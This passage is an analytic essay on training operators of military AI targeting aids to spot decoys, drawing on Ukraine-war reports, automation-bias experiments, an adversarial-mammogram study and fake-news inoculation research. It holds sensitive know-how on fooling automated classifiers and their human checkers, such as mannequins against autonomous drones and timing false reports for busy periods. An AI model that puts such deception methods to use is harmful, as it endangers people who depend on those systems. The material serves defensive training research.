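*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported in November that China was supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable military vehicles to attract Ukrainian drones. According to Defense One, the Chinese company JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles whose parts move by remote control. Learning to suspect vehicles that never change pose would not help an operator spot these decoys. Ukraine uses decoys too, and Shaw credits its wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers with drawing expensive Russian cruise missiles.

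Russian troops also use visible decoys to distract from hidden weapons. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found in December 2026. After a Russian weapon fires, Ukrainian drone crews searching for it may first find a dummy that the Russians have left in view near the real weapon. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said the Russians had similarly disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a better-camouflaged shelter nearby.

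An operator who recognizes such a dummy may move on and miss the real launcher, which the aid has not marked. A realistic exercise would reward trainees for searching around a decoy, and should include some decoys with nothing nearby so that the search doesn't become automatic.

Mannequins are the most direct sign that soldiers now take automatic recognition into account. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported in November that Russian forces had posed uniformed mannequins as air-defense teams along roads in occupied territory. Analysts at Exilenova+, a Telegram channel that published the footage, thought the mannequins were "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that choose and attack targets on their own. The analysts were inferring the purpose, and Militarnyi does not report whether the mannequins deceived any drones. If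 the analysts are right, training operators would not help against these mannequins, because no person approves the target before such a drone attacks.

Russian accounts of mannequins are just as hard to use as evidence. Lenta.ru's *Российский военный спасся от десятков дронов ВСУ благодаря одному предмету* (2026) repeats a story from the state news agency TASS about a soldier who survived an attack by more than 30 Ukrainian drones with the help of a mannequin. The source, a Russian assault unit commander, has an obvious interest in telling a good story. It may well be true, but one case doesn't show how often mannequins work or whether they fool software or people.

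### What these shares mean for an exercise

An exercise for air-defense operators can reasonably make 40 to 50 percent of the incoming drones decoys. That share is realistic for the war in Ukraine, so trainees would not learn to expect far more deception than they will meet. The exercise also has to specify the weapon, because its price affects how strong the evidence of a decoy must be before operators hold fire. Suppose an armed drone would do $1 million of damage and every interceptor hits. With 40 percent decoys and a $2,500 interceptor, operators should hold fire only if the evidence is about 600 times as likely to come from a decoy as from an armed drone. With a $500,000 missile, 1.5 times as likely is enough. An operator who trains with the expensive missile and then receives the cheap interceptor could hold fire too readily and let armed drones through.

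The share of decoys also needs to vary between waves. If every wave of 20 drones contains exactly 10 decoys, a trainee who has identified all 10 knows that the rest are armed. If each drone instead had an even chance of being a decoy, most waves would contain between 6 and 14. Real salvos might vary more, since the attacker can send the decoys ahead or concentrate them on one route.

These figures don't apply to an operator looking for tanks or launchers. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how many of the vehicles at the front are dummies. Even that number would not be enough, because the operator judges the aid's reports, and the aid reports dummies in plain view more often than hidden vehicles. Suppose an area contains 30 real launchers and 10 dummies. On each flight, the aid reports 10 percent of the real launchers, because their crews have hidden them well, and 80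 percent of the dummies. The operator then sees 3 reports of real launchers and 8 of dummies, so dummies account for 73 percent of the reports although they are only a quarter of the launchers.

Instructors should therefore decide how many real and false vehicles to place and how well to hide each one, and let those choices determine what the aid reports. If they set the share of decoys among the reports directly, they may create a mix that no plausible enemy would produce. Estimates for a particular front would have to come from units that inspect targets after striking them, and would probably be out of date within months.

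### Why war experience can teach distrust

Many of the best-documented successes in deception were against people or radar. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian forces made dummies from wood, canvas and plastic sheeting and imitated engine heat with household heaters and burning tires. According to the Modern War Institute article, they caused NATO to waste hundreds of precision weapons, years before today's machine-learning classifiers. Maurin's own evidence is a false radio call he made in January 2025, during the fighting for Pokrovsk, when he pretended to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone showed two soldiers coming out to search it, apparently with a prisoner. He offers only a proposal about automated classifiers. He expects that a classifier trained on confirmed examples would learn to label known decoys, so a new decoy might work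 only briefly.

War reports also overrepresent certain outcomes. The 42nd Brigade could publish a video of the dummy launcher because somebody recognized it, and the Russian commander could tell a story about a mannequin because the soldier survived. Neither kind of report shows what share of decoys operators catch. Collecting more reports wouldn't solve the problem, since the two sides publish different successes and leave out most of their failures.

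Wrongful rejections are even harder to find. Suppose an operator judges 100 reports, 80 of real targets and 20 of decoys, and accepts 12 of the decoys and rejects 10 of the real targets. Video of the strikes may expose many of the 12 wrongly accepted decoys, such as when an inflatable collapses instead of burning. The operator will learn of each wrongful rejection only if the target is later found to be real and somebody connects it with the earlier report. Almost all the mistakes that are discovered will therefore be cases of trusting the aid too much.

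An operator who learns from this experience has good reason to become more suspicious, even if there were already too many wrongful rejections. A unit that teaches new operators the lessons of its wasted strikes could spread the same bias. War experience may therefore produce blanket distrust even without poor instruction, although no published study seems to have checked this.

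## Experiments with people who use aids that sometimes fail

An experimenter who decides when an aid will fail can count both the failures that people catch and the correct outputs that they wrongly reject. War reports rarely mention the wrongful rejections. Psychologists have studied imperfect aids for decades, sometimes with soldiers and simulated rifles. The aids failed because the experimenters made them fail, not because an opponent had deceived the aids.

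### Identifying soldiers with an imperfect aid

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues had 91 students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain, with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The students answered wrongly in 27 percent of cases where the aid was wrong and 13 percent of cases where it was right. The researchers concluded that people over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it.

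That conclusion doesn't mean the students should have trusted the aid less, because anyone who gives weight to a usually reliable aid will make more mistakes when it is wrong. Suppose the two average rates apply to the 90 percent aid. In 1,000 pictures, the students would make 27 errors on the 100 that the aid got wrong and 117 on the 900 that it got right, for a total of 144. Accepting every answer from the aid would have produced only 100 errors. If contradicting the aid counts as rejecting its output, the students' d′ was about 1.74 and their c about 0.26, whereas the best c for that aid would have been about 1.26. With the 60 percent aid, the students' own judgment would have been very useful, because the same rates would give 186 errors, compared with 400 from accepting every answer.

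Canadian researchers simulated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to a possible target, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. A person who doesn't answer may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose there are 50 friends and 50 enemies. If 12 friends fail to answer, 81 percent of the people who don't answer are enemies, but if 25 fail to answer, only 67 percent are. A soldier with the less reliable device should therefore want more evidence before shooting.

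Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) compared each participant's criterion with the best criterion given the device's reliability. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian project, Bryant (2009) reports that participants were bad at estimating the reliability but relied on the device more appropriately once they knew the true figure. Knowing it improved their criterion but not their discrimination. This result is more encouraging than that of the firefighting experiment, in which a correct warning did not undo the expectations people formed in training. But an army can state its aid's reliability accurately only if the opponent has not changed it.

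In another experiment in the project, changing how the device worked and gave its answer affected people's trust in it but generally not how much they relied on it. An exercise that measures only operators' trust could therefore miss how much they rely on the aid.

Neyedli and colleagues published an experiment on the device's display in 2011. According to Bryant, participants did tell friends from enemies better when the display included a graphic that faded as the device became less reliable. They also relied on the device more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together rather than separately. The graphic probably helped because it showed people how much weight to give each answer. A targeting aid could display its confidence scores for the same purpose, but an opponent who can raise a decoy's score would then have another way to deceive the operator.

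Reiner and colleagues (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested 28 soldiers in an immersive simulation. The aid marked human targets but did not distinguish friends from enemies. It helped soldiers find targets, especially at night, and they identified marked targets better than unmarked ones. One likely reason is that the mark showed them where to look, which left more time to inspect the person.

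In some conditions, the aid was more likely to mark enemies than friends, or the reverse, so the mark was evidence of identity. For example, if an aid marks 90 of 100 enemies and 60 of 100 friends, 60 percent of the marked people are enemies, compared with 20 percent of the unmarked. The soldiers adjusted their criterion for marked targets in the right direction but not far enough, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta." Operators may also adjust too little when an opponent suddenly deploys many decoys. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about any known bias in the aid.

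### Disguise without an aid

*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) studied something closer to deception, although its participants had no aid. Thirty people, mostly recruited from a defense laboratory and universities, watched simulated soldiers appear one at a time and shot those they took for enemies. Friends and enemies differed in their uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. Each block of trials had ten friends and ten enemies. In eight of the ten blocks, two soldiers on one side had a feature of the other side, such as an enemy in a Canadian uniform.

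These changes did not measurably affect discrimination, but the criterion (c) shifted slightly. Bryant and Smith interpret a positive c as a greater readiness to shoot, but their formula gives the opposite. For example, someone who shoots 90 percent of enemies and 20 percent of friends is quite ready to shoot and has a c of about −0.22. With the sign corrected, participants were generally more reluctant to shoot when some enemies looked like friends, and readier to shoot when some friends looked like enemies. Consistent with this reading, people shot fewer enemies in the blocks where some enemies had a friend's uniform or rifle.

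The shift may not have been a change of attitude. Suppose the person in the example spares both disguised enemies and treats everyone else as before. The hit rate would fall from 90 to 72 percent, c would rise from −0.22 to 0.13, and d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.42. With only ten enemies in a block, the experiment could have missed a modest fall in d′. An exercise should therefore report results for disguised and ordinary targets separately, because a few successful disguises can otherwise look like a general change in caution.

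A briefing can also change how people judge everyone they meet. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after a briefing that described a general threat. The briefing made them more likely to report an enemy. They did not identify significantly more of the real enemies, but they mistook somewhat more friends and neutral people for enemies, a statistically marginal increase. A briefing that warned operators only that decoys were present could plausibly have the opposite effect and make them reject more real targets.

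### Training that includes failures

Researchers in Berlin have tested whether people use an aid more carefully if it fails during training. They were concerned with two related problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is failing to monitor or check an automated system enough. Automation bias is a tendency to follow an aid's advice without properly weighing other information, which can lead to omission and commission errors.

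Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could click on gauges and graphs to check for themselves. They also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times. They had spent an earlier four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid.

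The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenters told these students after each 20-minute unit how many faults they had detected. The aid handled all ten faults correctly for the other students. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

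Of the 11 students who had experienced missed alarms in training, 2 (18.2 percent) overlooked the first fault the aid missed in the test, compared with 8 of the 10 (80 percent) who had only received the warning. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, although chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The students who had experienced missed alarms had also been checking more while the aid was silent, with about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

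At the second missed fault, the error rates were 18.2 and 22.2 percent, so the warned students had apparently learned about as much from one missed fault during the test as the others had from training. They could learn from it because it eventually pushed the system out of its safe range. An operator who moves on from a wood that the system left unmarked may never find out that it hid a tank. Training with hidden targets could therefore matter more for operators than it did for the warned students, who soon caught up without it.

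The students did much worse with the false diagnosis, which 74 percent of them followed. The groups did not differ, but by then the aid had missed two faults for both groups. The first nine faults in the test allow a better comparison, because only one group had experienced failures at that point. During those faults, both groups checked about 60 percent of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms had made people watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, but had not made them check its diagnoses more carefully.

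In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) gave people false diagnoses during training instead. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but did not check more while the aid was silent. The last result is weaker evidence than the rest because it came from an exploratory analysis.

| Failure met in training | Later checks of diagnoses | Later checks while the aid was silent |
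|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | No measurable change | More |
| False diagnoses | More | No measurable change |

If the same holds for targeting aids, practice with decoys will teach operators to inspect the boxes on their screen but not to search outside them. Exercises would also need hidden vehicles, because an opponent who knew that a unit had trained only against decoys could concentrate on hiding vehicles instead.

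The comparison is not exact, because neither experiment gave trainees false alarms. The aid in Berlin misidentified a real fault, which resembles labeling a civilian truck as a missile launcher. An inflatable tank in an empty field is closer to a false alarm.

### How long the lesson lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 engineering students on a similar task. For half of them, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. In the half with no early failure, 9 of 44 students (20.4 percent) followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 (4.5 percent) in the half that had seen the aid fail.

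One failure therefore seems to have prevented most of the commission errors, but the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples puts the p-value at about 0.05. Nearly all the difference also came from the shorter sessions:

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

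The figures for 20 diagnoses are consistent with either a lasting benefit or one that had mostly worn off, but other measurements favor a lasting benefit. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4 percent of the necessary information, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and this difference persisted to the end. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as their trust returned. However, even the longer sessions lasted only two hours, while an operator may go months without meeting a decoy.

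In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) explain that all the students had been warned that the aid was not perfect and should always be checked. The students also had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. Those who had never seen it fail therefore knew the risk and could detect a false diagnosis.

Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues measured how often people rejected a correct diagnosis, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results. The 4.5 percent alone could reflect blanket distrust, but the students who experienced an early failure also gathered more of the necessary information and took no measurably longer to decide. One would not expect this if they had merely begun to reject more diagnoses.

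The task also made suspicion unusually useful, because the gauges clearly contradicted every false diagnosis. A suspicious person who read them properly would catch the failures and accept the correct diagnoses, so distrust led to better discrimination. An opponent tries to remove that contradiction. Suppose 90 percent of real launchers and 80 percent of heated dummies look warm in a thermal image. The likelihood ratio of a warm image, dummy to real, is then 0.89, which is hardly any evidence either way. An operator who is still suspicious after this check can only look for a better check or guess.

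### Looking without seeing

Some people made the necessary checks and still followed the aid. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, also reported in the 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that automated different amounts of the work. Of the 18 people who followed the first false diagnosis, 7 had skipped necessary checks and 11 had opened all the information that contradicted the aid.

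The people who caught the false diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than when the aid was right. Those who opened the same readings but followed the aid spent no longer than usual, which suggests they didn't notice the contradiction. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing."

To test this explanation in the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid, five of them after a complete check. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who caught the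 failure, 73 could recall everything they had checked.

A record that an operator opened the thermal image therefore does not prove that the operator took it in. To check, an instructor can stop the exercise after some decisions and ask, for example, which part of the vehicle was warm. Stopping only after mistakes would reveal that the decision was wrong, so the instructor should also stop after some correct decisions.

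People followed the first false diagnosis about equally often with all three aids, which differed in how much they automated. But those whose aid also carried out the repair were more likely to skip the most laborious checks, which required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. Weapon operators could likewise skip checks if targeting software leads them from a label to a strike in a few clicks and a proper check means redirecting a drone.

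### Why distrust sometimes spreads

Other experiments contradict the Berlin finding that people distrust only the function that failed. Muir and Moray (1996) had people operate a simulated process plant. When one function of an automatic component became unreliable, people also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component. Bahner and colleagues point out that this conflicts with their own results, since the alarm and the diagnosis in their experiment came from the same aid.

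Keller and Rice, in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, found that distrust of one aid can spread to another. Their participants kept a moving target in their sights in a flight simulation while monitoring gauges, each with its own aid. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one beside it.

In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), people watched video from a simulated search of an office building by unmanned ground vehicles. They received recommendations from two teammates, which could be two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. They could tell a reliable teammate from an unreliable one and adjusted their reliance accordingly, but the reliability of one teammate still biased how they judged the other. The strength and direction of this bias depended on which kinds of teammates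 they had.

The studies also measured different things. Muir and Moray measured how much trust people reported, whereas the Berlin researchers counted clicks. The 2012 experiment showed that trust can recover while checking stays the same. A person might trust an aid less in general but change only the checks that had recently proved useful. The Berlin studies were also small, so they could have missed a moderate spread from one function to the other.

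Knowledge of the system may also matter. The Berlin students had practiced diagnosing faults for hours without the aid and could see that detecting a fault and naming it were different jobs. Keller and Rice's participants had to decide about several gauges while steering, and a single attitude toward all the aids would have saved them effort. If this explanation is right, distrust should spread more among operators who are busy or don't understand how the aid works, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

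Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (taking no precautions while the system is silent). In some experiments, missed alarms reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. If decoys have the same effect as false alarms, practice with decoys might also make operators search unmarked areas more. Bahner and colleagues say it is an open question whether compliance and reliance are independent.

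Either result creates a problem for trainers. If distrust stays with one function, practice with decoys leaves operators unprepared for hidden tanks. If it spreads, a run of bad labels from a drone's camera software could make operators doubt a radar aid that nobody has fooled. Instructors can find out which is happening by including cases in an exercise that the training did not cover. For example, after a round with decoys only, they could count the hidden vehicles operators find and the correct radar reports operators reject.

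### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." The review also reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

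The Berlin experiments support the part of this view that concerns instructions. All the students in the 2008 experiment had received a warning, but 80 percent of those with no experience of failures overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. Telling operators that decoys exist and that they should check every report is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The evidence on training is more favorable, if the training includes failures. Experiencing missed alarms in training cut omission errors at the first missed fault from 80 to 18.2 percent, and experiencing one false diagnosis cut later commission errors from 20.4 to 4.5 percent. Some errors remained in both cases, so the claim is defensible if "prevented" means eliminated, but it would be wrong to infer that training does no good. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the 2012 paper, which recommends considering the value of practical experience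 with failures when training operators.

If operators miss a contradiction because they are no longer processing what they look at, as the review's emphasis on attention suggests they might, teaching them more signs of a decoy won't help much. They may need fewer simultaneous tasks, or a display that makes the contradiction hard to overlook. Having a colleague check the same report may not help either, because Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

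More recent work suggests that feedback about trust is not enough. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback intended to bring people's trust into line with an aid's reliability did not improve how accurately they used the aid. Making the aid more transparent helped, but adding the feedback brought no further benefit. Telling operators that they trust an aid too much does not explain which of its reports are false. The result fits the phishing experiments, in which people learned more from detailed feedback than from being told only whether they were right.

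### Failures that no opponent chose

The experimenters scripted the failures, so the timing did not depend on what participants were doing. An opponent would choose the timing to its advantage. Suppose an operator properly checks 95 percent of reports in quiet periods but only 40 percent in busy ones, and a proper check always exposes a false report. If a tenth of all reports arrive in busy periods and false reports occur at random, the operator will catch about 90 percent of the false ones. If the opponent sends all of its false reports in busy periods, the same operator will catch only 40 percent.

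An opponent could also exploit distrust that is limited to one function. It might put out crude decoys for a week, so that operators spend their time inspecting boxes, and then move real launchers under nets. None of the Berlin experiments included an opponent who could observe which checks people had stopped making and adapt.

The failures were also equally easy to expose each time, because the same accurate gauges were always available. Deceptions vary much more in how easy they are to expose. The good results with scripted failures are therefore best read as an estimate of how much practice can improve checking, not of how many deceptions trained operators would catch.

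Newer studies use settings closer to military operations. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) looks at fighter pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft using software that makes recommendations. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision* (2026) examines how an aid's tendency toward one kind of error affects people trying to prevent a drone collision. Both address how errors affect trust, not whether people can tell when an aid has been deceived. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people with a learned classifier while an opponent chose how to fool it.

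## Experiments that trained people to spot deception

Nobody appears to have published a trial that trained military operators to spot deception of a machine-learning targeting aid and then tested them on cases with and without deception. Two recent experiments used similar tasks, but they measured how people respond to wrong advice rather than whether training helps them recognize it.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had people do drone surveillance in virtual reality with cues from an AI, some of which were wrong. They combined the individual answers into simulated team votes. In poor light, the majority of an eight-person team was right 99 percent of the time when the cue was right and 43 percent when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing.

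The teams could tell right cues from wrong ones fairly well, but they needed strong evidence before they contradicted the AI. If contradicting a cue counts as rejecting it, the majority rejected 43 percent of the wrong cues and 1 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ (sensitivity) of about 2.1 and a c (response bias) of about 1.3. The published averages imply that about one cue in six was wrong. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c at that rate would be about 0.75, and adopting it would have cut the teams' error rate only from about 10 percent to 9 percent. Asking people how sure they were would not have reliably exposed the wrong cues, because even very confident people were right only about 58 percent of the time when the cue was wrong.

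In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice trials with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft twice, first on their own and then after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst. The practice covered how to identify aircraft but not how to recognize deceived software. An exercise could still borrow the design, because comparing operators' judgments before and after they see the aid's label shows how far the label changed their minds.

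Experiments that did try to teach people to recognize deception come from medicine, news and email.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

The closest experiment to the missing trial involved five breast radiologists. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They then used generative networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from others. The altered images fooled the classifier in 69 percent of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer fooled the classifier more often (95.5 percent) than adding them (65.5 percent).

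The radiologists began with 100 images that they knew were real. They then judged whether each of another 100 was real, not knowing that all were. Next, they judged 436 images, about half of them altered. For the training, each radiologist studied 100 pairs, each a real image and its altered version, beside a third picture showing the difference between them. Nobody explained the differences or tested anyone on them. The training took 19 to 32 minutes. Finally, the radiologists judged 440 new images, again about half of them altered.

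The table gives the share of each kind of image that the radiologists identified correctly. Zhou and colleagues did not report d′, so the last two columns give values calculated from their figures with the usual formula. The radiologists could also answer "unsure," which counts here as wrong. None gave that answer for more than 6 percent of the images in either test.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered, before | Altered, after | Real, before | Real, after | d′ before | d′ after |
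|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (14) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Reader 2 (13) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Reader 3 (12) | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2.22 (corrected) | 1.91 |
| Reader 4 (7) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 2.11 | 2.17 |
| Reader 5 (under 1) | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.23 |

After the training, Reader 2 recognized 14 percentage points more of the altered images but 16 points fewer of the real ones. Counting only the altered images would have made her training look successful. Her d′ hardly changed, while her criterion fell from 0.18 to −0.21, which means she had become more suspicious of all the images. With about 220 images of each kind, chance could easily explain the small change in d′ but not the change in criterion. She and Reader 1 also repeated the whole test with smaller, less detailed images. Reader 2 again recognized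 more of the altered images (47%, up from 31%) and fewer of the real ones (71%, down from 92%).

Reader 3 did better. After the training, she caught about 33 more altered images but wrongly rejected about six more real ones, and her overall accuracy rose from 67 to 75 percent. Her score of 1.00 on real images before the training was rounded. She recognized all the real images of cancer but only 99 percent of the healthy ones, so she must have wrongly rejected one of the 215 real images. Correcting for that mistake gives a d′ of 2.22 before the training, which fell to 1.91 afterward.

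The fall in d′ is weak evidence that she got worse. When someone makes almost no mistakes of one kind, a few more change d′ a lot, and the formula also assumes that altered images vary no more than real ones. The figures also don't show that she learned to recognize alterations, since she may only have become slightly more willing to call an image fake. If only 50 of 1,000 images were altered, she would make about 37 errors at her old rates and 53 at her new ones.

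The other three readers did not measurably improve at recognizing altered images. Reader 1 became worse at recognizing real ones, and Reader 4, the most accurate from the start, stayed the same. Reader 5, the least experienced, became worse at spotting alterations and, after training, rejected real images at least as readily as altered ones. Across all five readers, the average share of altered images recognized rose from 46 to 49 percent, the average share of real images recognized fell from 83 to 78 percent, and overall accuracy stayed at 64 percent.

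Zhou and colleagues write that the training "showed promise," which seems to overstate the results. They also argue that wrongly suspecting a real mammogram is tolerable because a clinic can easily check it again. A targeting cell can recheck as easily only if the target stays where it is and a second sensor is available.

Five people are too few to estimate how well this training works in general. The study also had no comparison group that judged both sets of images without studying the pairs in between, so fatigue, practice or a harder second set could have hidden a benefit or produced an apparent one.

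In the earlier round, where every image was real, Readers 2, 4 and 5 each failed to recognize 40 to 47 percent of the images as real. Reader 4 then recognized 94 percent of the real images in the mixed set, up from 60 percent, although nobody had told her which answers were right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing altered images helped the radiologists recognize real ones. Operators who hear about decoys before they have seen any might similarly mistake ordinary vehicles for decoys.

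Explaining an attack in words doesn't seem to be enough either. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) studied an attack that makes a picture change into a different one when software shrinks it. Of 78 qualifying participants, only two said outright that someone had tampered with the images. The researchers then explained the attack and asked which three of seven images it had affected. People still missed many altered images and flagged many unaltered ones. They had not taken the same quiz before the explanation, so it may still have helped somewhat.

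### Games that teach people to spot false news

Experiments on false news involve far more people. Many test inoculation, which exposes people to weakened misinformation so that they will resist stronger forms later. In the browser game *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players produce false news and try to win followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19 with three techniques. The military equivalent would be to have operators briefly play the opposing force before returning to their own screens.

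Early studies reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five of these studies and also considered the true headlines. People had rated each headline on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could draw a curve of the trade-offs between the two kinds of error. They measured discrimination by the area under that curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true headline is rated more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that people call more headlines false.

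Four of the experiments had both a group that played the game and a comparison group that played *Tetris* or nothing:

| Experiment | Group | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 198 people | Game | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | Comparison | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 118 people | Game | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Comparison | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
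| *Bad News*, 110 people | Game | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| | Comparison | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 386 people | Game | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | Comparison | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In all four experiments, players became clearly more suspicious of headlines in general. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved significantly only with *Go Viral!*, where the comparison group improved too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mostly make people more inclined to call any headline false.

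The largest study in the reanalysis, with 13,564 players and no comparison group, did find that discrimination improved, from 0.88 to 0.91. But the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had received so much news coverage that many players must have known they were true. Players could have become more suspicious in general and still accepted the headlines they knew. An exercise would have the same flaw if all its real tanks had hot engines, because operators could become more suspicious and still recognize those tanks as real.

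Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 353 participants, who rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. (The original study used only three true tweets.) Among *Bad News* players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change, and a statistical comparison favored "no effect" over "some effect" by about eight to one. In one team's data, belief in false tweets fell significantly more than belief in true ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the data from all four teams.

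One study of 1,002 people in India found a clear improvement in discrimination. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality but reversed the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. Among those who saw the sets in the original order, bias rose but discrimination did not.

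Supporters of inoculation have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford considers the analysis rigorous but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were too easy to recognize, adding more of them would not remove it.

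*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, described early results from 13 experiments, mainly on warning labels and media literacy. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such measures help people tell the two apart or just make them more skeptical. They also reported that in 203 of 303 comparisons from earlier research, people made more errors on true news than on false news, so many people may be too suspicious before any training.

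Part of this dispute may be about the size of the effect. In the table above, discrimination rose slightly in three of the four game groups. A rise from 0.73 to 0.75 corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.87 to 0.95. An experiment with a hundred players will usually miss a change that small, but a pooled analysis of thousands may find it. This doesn't explain why the pooled analyses also disagree about suspicion. Until someone outside the two camps resolves that disagreement, it would be unwise to expect a short session in which operators play the deceiver to make them much better at recognizing deception.

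### Practice with feedback

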